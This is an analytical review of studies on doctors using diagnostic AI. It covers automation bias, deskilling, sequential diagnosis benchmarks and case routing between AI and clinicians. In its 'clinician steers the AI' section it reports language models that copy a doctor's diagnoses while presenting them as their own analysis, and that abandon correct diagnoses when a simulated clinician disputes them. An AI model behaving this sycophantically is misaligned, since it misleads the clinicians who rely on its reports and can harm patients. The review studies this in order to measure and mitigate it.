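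Experience offers some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

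A missing flag can mislead as well. The same review reports that ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that the breast was healthy. It is some evidence of that, but the readers could find most of these cancers from the image alone.

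### Faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of them received the original recommendations, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

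According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on each of those cases by about 28 points.

This difference probably overstates automation bias. In those three cases, one group had good advice and the other had bad advice, so even a physician who spotted and ignored every error would have been at a disadvantage. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could not separate the effect of losing good advice from the effect of believing bad advice. Jabbour's trial measured accuracy without AI, so it is better evidence that doctors do worse with bad advice than with no advice.

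The Pakistani trial also included no untrained physicians for comparison. Its physicians still over-relied on AI after 20 hours of training, but the training may have reduced the problem.

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

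Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that doctors can use a warning that points to a particular answer. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes is less useful, because it gives a doctor no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The trial doesn't repeat the earlier measurement of harm, because both groups received faulty advice.

The traffic light may work less well outside an experiment. Researchers wrote these errors into the recommendations, and other models can probably detect errors of that kind. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the other models may make the same one, because they were trained on similar text. They would then give the wrong answer a green light, and the doctor would be more confident in it than without the light.

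### Why experts may distrust AI more

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it is one possible cause of automation neglect. The Danish physicians may have shown it when they gave 41% less weight to an AI result than to an equally accurate dipstick result, since little except the label differed between the two.

Doctors don't always treat AI advice differently from human advice, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

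Experts seem more inclined than beginners to disregard AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists more often agreed with wrong AI output. This independence protects experts from bad advice, but it could also lead them to ignore good advice.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Norway. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen.

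With the AI's help, seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. Six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that aversion to the AI might be one reason the experienced doctors did not improve, and they mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. This explanation is untested because they didn't measure anyone's attitude to the AI.

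Experts also have a good reason to overrule an AI more often. Suppose a doctor and an AI answer yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. The table shows how often the doctor is right when the two disagree.

| Doctor's accuracy alone | AI is right 85% of the time | AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 11% |
| 90% | 61% | 32% |

A beginner who disagrees with the weaker AI should normally switch to its answer, but an expert can sensibly ignore it. With the better AI, the expert should normally switch too, and the habit of ignoring the AI, which used to prevent errors, now causes them. Experts may be slow to notice the change, because an upgraded AI can look the same on the screen and because people remember the times they beat it, as Dawes observed of formulas.

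### When the clinician steers the AI

A doctor's opinion can also change the AI's. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used 21 variants of eight language models. Variants of the same model differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

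Each model first listed diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then listed them again after receiving a clinician's diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to carry out its own analysis. The clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis in the expert version, but omitted it and included some harmful next steps in the misleading version.

After expert input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. After misleading input, they included it 5.4 points less often, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 variants. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

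The expert's list included the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading list left the correct diagnosis out, so a model did worse only if it dropped a diagnosis it would otherwise have named. These averages therefore don't mean that good input helps four times as much as bad input harms.

Everett and colleagues had noticed similar copying in their trial, and Lopez and colleagues confirmed it using the real doctors' answers. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's list 8.3% of the time when it was not given the doctor's answer, and 79.4% when it was. The doctor can't easily detect this, because the model presents the copied diagnoses as its own analysis.

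An AI's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence when the AI copies the doctor's opinion. Suppose a doctor is 50% sure of a diagnosis, and an AI that has seen only the case agrees 80% of the time when the doctor is right and 20% of the time when the doctor is wrong. The AI's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of the diagnosis to 80%.

Now suppose the AI is given the doctor's answer first and copies it in half the cases where it would have disagreed. It then agrees 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and agreement should raise the probability that the doctor is right only to 60%. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will still think it is 80%.

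A model's agreement can be very weak evidence once a doctor has argued with it. In another part of the study, a simulated clinician disputed GPT-4o's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis every time when its own was wrong and the clinician's was correct. It also switched 97% of the time when its own was correct and the clinician's was plausible but wrong. A switch therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 in favour of the clinician's diagnosis, where 1 would mean no evidence either way.

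The GPT-5 variants that reasoned before answering switched to a correct diagnosis about 27% of the time and to a wrong one about 6% of the time. Their agreement is more informative, with a ratio of about 4, but they kept a wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician was right. The older models GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were among the easiest to steer, so current models may be more resistant to input, whether it is good or bad.

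### Remedies for steering

The models also repeated many of the clinician's harmful suggestions. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times, asked clinicians to rate how much harm each suggestion could do, and then tried keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs.

| Possible harm | Suggestions repeated in at least one run | Suggestions repeated in most runs |
|---|---|---|
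| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column makes the models look worse than they would to a doctor who asks once, because a suggestion counts even if it appeared in only one run out of 20. But the filter clearly removes many harmful suggestions, because the models repeat most of them inconsistently. If a model makes a bad suggestion in 20% of independent runs, the chance that it appears in more than half of 20 runs is below one in 1,000. A good suggestion that appears in 80% of runs will almost always pass the filter.

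The filter also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions, and it cannot remove an error that a model makes consistently. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions in most of its runs, so the filter did not remove them.

Stating uncertainty is simpler. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence to the clinician's input saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. They also tried telling the model that the user was inexperienced, and tried both together. Before these changes, GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of runs when given misleading input, compared with 75.5% when given the case alone. All three prompts eliminated this difference, and none removed the benefit of expert input.

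The prompts were less successful against the most dangerous advice. Across the three models tested, the share of mildly harmful suggestions that a model repeated at least once fell from 53.1% to 20.7%, but for potentially fatal suggestions it fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 repeated more of the potentially fatal suggestions than before. A doctor who is confidently wrong also has no reason to add the sentence, so the software would have to add it every time.

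For models that are easy to steer, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's opinion before giving it the clinician's. But reading the AI's opinion first may sway the clinician. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, particularly if it came with a language model's explanation. This is another reason to collect the two opinions separately before comparing them.

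### Losing the skill to disagree

Doctors might lose the skill of forming a separate opinion if they seldom use it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI for finding polyps, and afterwards they had it on for some days and off for others.

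Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

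In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on and 22.4% when it was off, so the AI seems to help. But they had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they ever used it, so it doesn't seem to improve on their earlier performance. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without it.

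The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it compares two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

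Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. She also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods, so if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they probably missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

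van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a less alarming interpretation. Doctors who can rely on an AI to spot polyps may put their effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This could be a good use of their attention while the AI is on, but it is a problem when the AI is off or wrong.

A later study found no decline in detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that developers of the AI were on the research team. Doctors might also have improved for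 other reasons.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so the two groups of patients may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

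Pedersen and colleagues designed their Norwegian trial to test for deskilling directly. The 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The inexperienced doctors found larger polyps in 31.9% of patients in the first phase and 36.3% in the last. For the experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. Neither change was statistically clear.

This doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, and a fall to 23% would be almost as large as the one in the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas.

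Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors would have become less vigilant without losing the skill, though the effect on patients examined on days without AI would be the same.

### How copying removes a signal

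A doctor who keeps their skill but doesn't use it adds nothing to the AI's answer. The man with the nodule had a 47% probability of cancer after the AI flagged his scan. If an independent radiologist with the same accuracy also flagged it, the probability would rise to 88%. It would rise by less if the radiologist copied the AI's answer on some scans and read the others independently, and nobody knew which were which.

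| Share of scans on which the radiologist copies the AI | Likelihood ratio of the radiologist's agreement | Probability of cancer when both flag the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 88% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 52% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 47% |

Copying a quarter of the AI's answers removes most of the value of the second reading, because it raises the chance that the radiologist agrees with a false alarm from 10% to 32.5%. When both readings indicate cancer, the probability of cancer is now 50%. This is below the man's 60% threshold for surgery, so agreement no longer justifies an operation.

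The hospital would not see the problem in its records, because the radiologist and the AI would agree more often than before. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' performance separately with and without AI, to find out how much independent skill remains, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

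## AI systems that gather and combine evidence themselves

In most of the experiments so far, a clinician had collected the facts before the AI saw anything. *DxDirector* argues that this leaves doctors with a heavy workload, and presents a language model trained to work from a patient's first vague complaint. To gather and combine all the evidence itself, an AI would have to choose the questions and tests, weigh each result, decide when it had enough evidence and propose a plan.

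### Turning published cases into consultations

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built at Microsoft, of most of these abilities. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The participant, a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, the participant at first learns only that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and a swollen, bleeding tonsil area that did not improve with medication. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

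A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers participants' requests. It reveals a result only if the participant orders that test, and it refuses vague requests such as "blood work". If the published case doesn't include the result, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. Nori and colleagues had first let it reply "not available", but this hinted to participants that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

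A second language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the Judge on only five.

The benchmark also adds up spending. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the participant asks, and ends when the participant orders a test. Test prices come from a list that a large US health system published in 2023.

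### A panel played by one model

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes a single language model play five doctors who discuss the case. Each has a different job:

- keeping a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updating their probabilities after every finding
- choosing up to three tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses
- arguing against the leading diagnosis and proposing tests that could disprove it
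- opposing expensive tests that would reveal little, and suggesting cheaper ones that give the same information
- checking that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent

After the discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. In one version, the software first estimates the price of each test, and the panel can then cancel the order. The panel stops when its certainty about a diagnosis passes a set threshold.

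The man with the nodule shows how choosing tests this way can save money. After the AI's flag, his probability of cancer was 47%. A blood test that is abnormal equally often with and without cancer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't worth ordering. Asking whether he has an old chest X-ray costs almost nothing. Suppose he has one from two years ago that shows the nodule at its present size. If 5% of cancers and 50% of harmless nodules stay the same size for two years, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and his probability of cancer falls to about 8%.

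Nori and colleagues describe a similar saving in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 suspected poisoning by an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

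### What the 2025 figures show

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 80% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 82% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3, which scored 79% without the panel. The panel mainly helped o3 reach the same accuracy with far less testing. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

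Microsoft's announcement, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), reports an accuracy of up to 85% and a lower cost than physicians, but no setting in the table achieves both. The most accurate one costs more than twice as much per case as the physicians did. Moving from the limited budget to several panels adds $4,787 per case and produces 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, or about $85,000 for each additional one. That could be worth paying if the disease is curable, but not if nothing can be done about it, so choosing a setting takes judgement as well as prediction.

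The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Of the 21, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and none could use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. In practice, a generalist would look things up and refer such a patient to a specialist. Still, the best of the physicians got only 41% of cases right, fewer than GPT-4o.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the AI's lead. The physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those cases as on the older ones.

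### A fairer comparison

*Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. In this version, MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 cases, according to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians without references scored 22%, and physicians with textbooks and internet search scored 36%. If the physicians in the two conditions were equally good, access to references narrowed MAI-DxO's lead from 61 percentage points to 47.

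These physicians were generalists, and 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether an AI with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on who would otherwise treat the patient, which might be one generalist in a remote clinic or five specialists in a university hospital.

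The new version also includes cases from a US emergency department, which are closer to ordinary practice than a journal's most puzzling cases. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and physicians 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the panel brings only limited gains in emergencies. The gains may be limited because an emergency leaves less room for a clever choice of tests.

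DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts a case from the paper in which the panel did help. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation with several causes. With the panel, the system linked the gum and tooth problems to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

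### Second opinions on emergency patients

Another *Science* paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, April 2026), tested only how well an AI interprets evidence it is given. The study included patients already treated in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers graded the AI's diagnoses at three points between the patient's first assessment and admission to hospital.

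OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview gave a correct or close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that second opinions from AI may be most useful early in a patient's care, when doctors have little information.

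The value of a second opinion depends on how often it is right when the first is wrong, which these averages don't show. Out of 100 patients, the AI could correctly diagnose as few as 12 of those the physician misdiagnosed, or as many as 45. If it is 12, the physician is never right when the AI is wrong, and so adds nothing to its diagnoses. If it is 45, the physician correctly diagnoses 33 patients whom the AI misdiagnoses, and someone who could always tell which of them to believe would be right about all 100.

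This is stronger evidence than a test on invented cases because the patients were real, but the opinions came too late to affect their care. epocrates recommends using such models to supplement physicians until prospective studies have been done.

### Consultations with actors and invented patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducts the conversation itself. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which actors playing patients consulted AMIE and primary care physicians by text, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate test on 302 published cases, in which AMIE did well both alone and as an aid to physicians.

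An actor can answer unexpected questions, which makes this a harder test than a written case. But the actor knows the script and has no physical signs of illness, such as a swollen liver, for a doctor to find. Consulting by text also deprives physicians of cues they normally use, namely the patient's face, voice and way of walking, while AMIE can work without them.

Nkansah and colleagues tested newer models on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. They compared eight physicians, three of them still in specialist training, with four language models and Doctorina, a commercial system that coordinates several AI components. In each case, the physician or AI system questioned a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis, a plan for further tests and an initial treatment. Physicians rated the plans, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

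| | First diagnosis correct | Plan for tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82% | 89 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 79% | 86 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71% | 81 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 72 | 63 |
| Physicians | 57% | 67 | 61 |

Doctorina's narrow lead over Kimi K3 in diagnosis deserves little weight, because Doctorina's maker ran the study and the difference could be due to chance. The physicians' low scores are harder to dismiss, since even the weakest AI scored above them in every column. However, people or software wrote these patient cases with a particular answer in mind, whereas a real patient with a cough may never get a definite diagnosis.

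The accuracy of Doctorina's diagnoses and the quality of its treatment plans were only loosely related. In 23 cases it named the right disease, but at least one of its two plans was rated below "good". In 14 others it named the wrong disease, yet both plans were rated good or excellent. This makes sense because several diagnoses can justify the same treatment, and a correct diagnosis doesn't settle which treatment is best for the patient.

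Doctorina was also somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers ran it twice, 143 patients received a valid answer both times. For 17 of them, the first diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other.

### Plans that leave out something essential

A system can score well on average and still produce a few dangerous plans. NOHARM, the safety test that Wu and colleagues also used in their trial with physicians, checks for these directly. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

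Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The best system made severe errors in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. The strict scoring may have inflated this share, as it may have in the trial.

Omissions are hard for a doctor to catch. A doctor reading a plan can notice a dangerous drug listed in it, but can spot a missing item only by already knowing it should be there, and the doctors who most need the advice are the least likely to know.

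As a baseline, Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model was safer than this, with the worst leaving two-thirds as many patients at risk and the best less than a tenth as many. The comparison is useful where a patient would wait months for a specialist. Elsewhere the baseline is too easy to beat, because the patient's own doctor would have done something.

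The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because the tools' makers had already tuned the instructions.

### Models that check one another

If most dangerous errors are omissions, a second model might detect what the first left out. Wu and colleagues tried having a model review its own plan, having a second model revise another model's plan, and having one model merge several independent plans. Some of these setups did better than the best single model, but others did not. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

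Suppose, for example, that the first model leaves out an essential action in 20 of 100 cases. A strong reviewer restores it in 15 of them and wrongly deletes an essential action in 2 of the other 80, which leaves 7 faulty plans. A weak reviewer restores it in only 8 and wrongly deletes an essential action in 14 of the other 80, which leaves 26 faulty plans, compared with 20 if there had been no review.

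Teams of models from different companies also did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, which suggests that models from different companies share fewer errors. One model plays all five of MAI-DxO's doctors, so they probably share more errors than five different models would.

Even models from different companies share many errors. In the Polish study, all five AI systems gave the wrong first diagnosis in 8 of the 150 cases. Based on the error rates in the table, far fewer than one such case would be expected if the systems' errors were independent. The physicians who saw those patients were also wrong in seven of the eight, so the cases may have been difficult or the official answers doubtful. In either case, agreement among the five systems is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

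Bokov and colleagues tested a panel of simulated specialists on published cases. Eight language models each wrote opinions from several specialists' points of view and then combined them into one report through rounds of review. With structured instructions, the combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The biggest improvements were in setting priorities, keeping to the facts and reasoning coherently. A language model calibrated on physicians' ratings assigned the scores.

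The discussion may explain only part of the improvement, because the combined reports also used much more computation. Bokov and colleagues cite a large comparison in which teams of medical AI agents were only moderately more accurate than single models, although they generated and read more than ten times as much text. They also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority opinion. The strongest model again mattered most; this was GPT-5.6, which led on every criterion.

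### Unusual patients and missing facts

Language models can reason poorly even when their final diagnosis is right. In a study by Rao and colleagues, they were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible ones (HealthDay, 2026). M3 Global Research adds that they tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when several were plausible, and that the researchers considered them unready to make decisions on their own. Nori and colleagues also saw o3 settle too early, which is why one member of the panel argues against the others.

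Settling on a diagnosis too early matters most for an atypical patient, whose first few symptoms point to the wrong disease. MAI-DxO was tested on journal cases, which are chosen partly for being unusual, and its results suggest that a system can handle many such patients if it keeps looking for contrary evidence. But a system can also react to irrelevant details. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each case, adding facts, such as an old illness, that specialists had confirmed should not change the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

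Incomplete records are a harder problem, and the benchmarks largely don't test it. The Gatekeeper invents any result that the original file lacks. Wu and colleagues added information to some of their cases so that a specialist could answer properly. A real record may omit the patient's medicines or contain a mistake that someone copied years ago, and the right response may be to say that the question can't yet be answered.

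Results on real records have been mixed. Hager and colleagues (2024) used 2,400 real cases, and Nkansah and colleagues report that general-purpose models did worse than physicians on such data, and worse still when they had to collect the information step by step. Those models were older than o3. Later, o1-preview beat physicians on the Boston emergency patients, but it did not have to collect any information.

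### What the tests leave out

In Microsoft's benchmark, a participant who asks about the patient's abdomen receives a reliable description, in medical language, of what someone found by pressing on it. An AI could direct a nurse to do this examination, but the result would depend on the nurse's skill as well as the AI's choice of question.

The man with the nodule would also be a less reliable source than the Gatekeeper. He might forget an old X-ray, or play down his weight loss because he fears an operation. A doctor might notice his loose collar, or his wife's expression when he says he is eating well. Nobody asked for these signs or wrote them down, so a benchmark made from written cases can't show whether an AI would miss them.

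These benchmarks also don't measure how well an AI would follow a patient over time. The Gatekeeper returns every result immediately, and the case ends with the diagnosis. For the man with the nodule, a second scan in three months might be the best test, because growth would make cancer more likely. A doctor who sees him again can also find out whether a treatment worked.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false alarms. A system that always expects a rare disease would do well on these cases and badly in an ordinary clinic. Their scoring also includes financial cost but not pain, risk or waiting. By that scoring, a biopsy is worth ordering whenever it is cheap and informative, even if the patient has a weak heart that makes it dangerous or would refuse the operation that might follow. The panel stops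 at the same threshold of certainty for everyone, although how certain a patient needs to be depends on what he stands to gain or lose.

Companies have released stronger models since most of these tests. These models would probably interpret the same facts better and omit less, but most of the missing elements concern what the AI can access and whose values it uses, and a more capable model doesn't change those by itself. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that will compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with physicians'. 박 reports that work with real patients there has begun, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes the study as planned.

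## Dividing cases between AI and clinician

If a hospital's AI can handle some cases by itself, the hospital can give each case to either the AI or a doctor, whichever is more likely to decide it correctly. It doesn't have to use the AI for every patient or ask a doctor to combine the AI's answer with their own.

Selective automation means letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and sending the rest to a clinician. For example, if an AI and a group of clinicians could each read the same 1,000 scans, the AI would decide the scans in which it was confident and the clinicians would decide the others.

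| | AI right | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|
| 600 scans on which the AI is confident | 588 (98%) | 558 (93%) |
| 400 scans on which the AI is unsure | 300 (75%) | 340 (85%) |
| All 1,000 scans | 888 | 898 |

If the AI decides the 600 scans and the clinicians decide the 400, together they get 588 + 340 = 928 right. That is 30 more than the clinicians get alone, even though the AI is less accurate overall. The clinicians also read only 400 scans instead of 1,000. This division achieves complementarity, and nobody has to weigh two opinions about the same scan, so correlation neglect and automation neglect can't cause errors.

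The gain depends on clinicians being more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI has low confidence. If clinicians were right on only 70% of those 400 scans, the AI should decide every case.

Learning to defer takes this into account. A second program, the router, learns from past cases how well the AI and the clinicians do on each kind of case, and then chooses which of them gets each new case. Suppose 100 of the 400 unsure scans are blurred, and the AI gets 70 right while the clinicians get only 60. A router that has learned this gives the blurred scans to the AI as well, and the total number of correct readings rises from 928 to 938.

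*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on the X-rays and readings from the radiology experiment. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with the AI 92.3%. A router that chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. A router that could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction scored 97.5% and sent 38% of cases to a radiologist.

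This is surprising, because the original analysis of the experiment found that a radiologist with the AI was seldom the best choice. The best routers needed only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart, as input. They had apparently learned which findings each option works well for, rather than which patients are difficult. There were only 324 X-rays, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings as if one person had made them. They found the same pattern in two larger collections, but had to simulate the AI's answers and the assisted readings there.

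### An experiment on fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, calculated the best way to divide cases and then tested it. Two of the three had worked on the radiology experiment. In this non-medical task, members of the public, who could look things up online, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

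The method needs only one curve, V(*x*), which is how often people are right when the AI's stated probability is *x*. The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities so that, for example, 90% of the statements given a probability of 90% were true. Anyone who simply followed the AI on those statements would be right 90% of the time. The AI should therefore decide whenever

V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

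The 1,501 people in the first stage did worse than the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, though an ideal reasoner never would. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they should decide those cases.

The fact-checkers under-responded to confident predictions, mainly because they were too sure of their own opinions. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but they didn't overrate themselves. The fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true.

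In the second stage, new participants judged statements under several arrangements.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction on the rest, but showing it added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An unsure prediction contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that an ideal statistical combination of each person's answer and the AI's prediction would reach 75.3%, so dividing the cases gave up very little.

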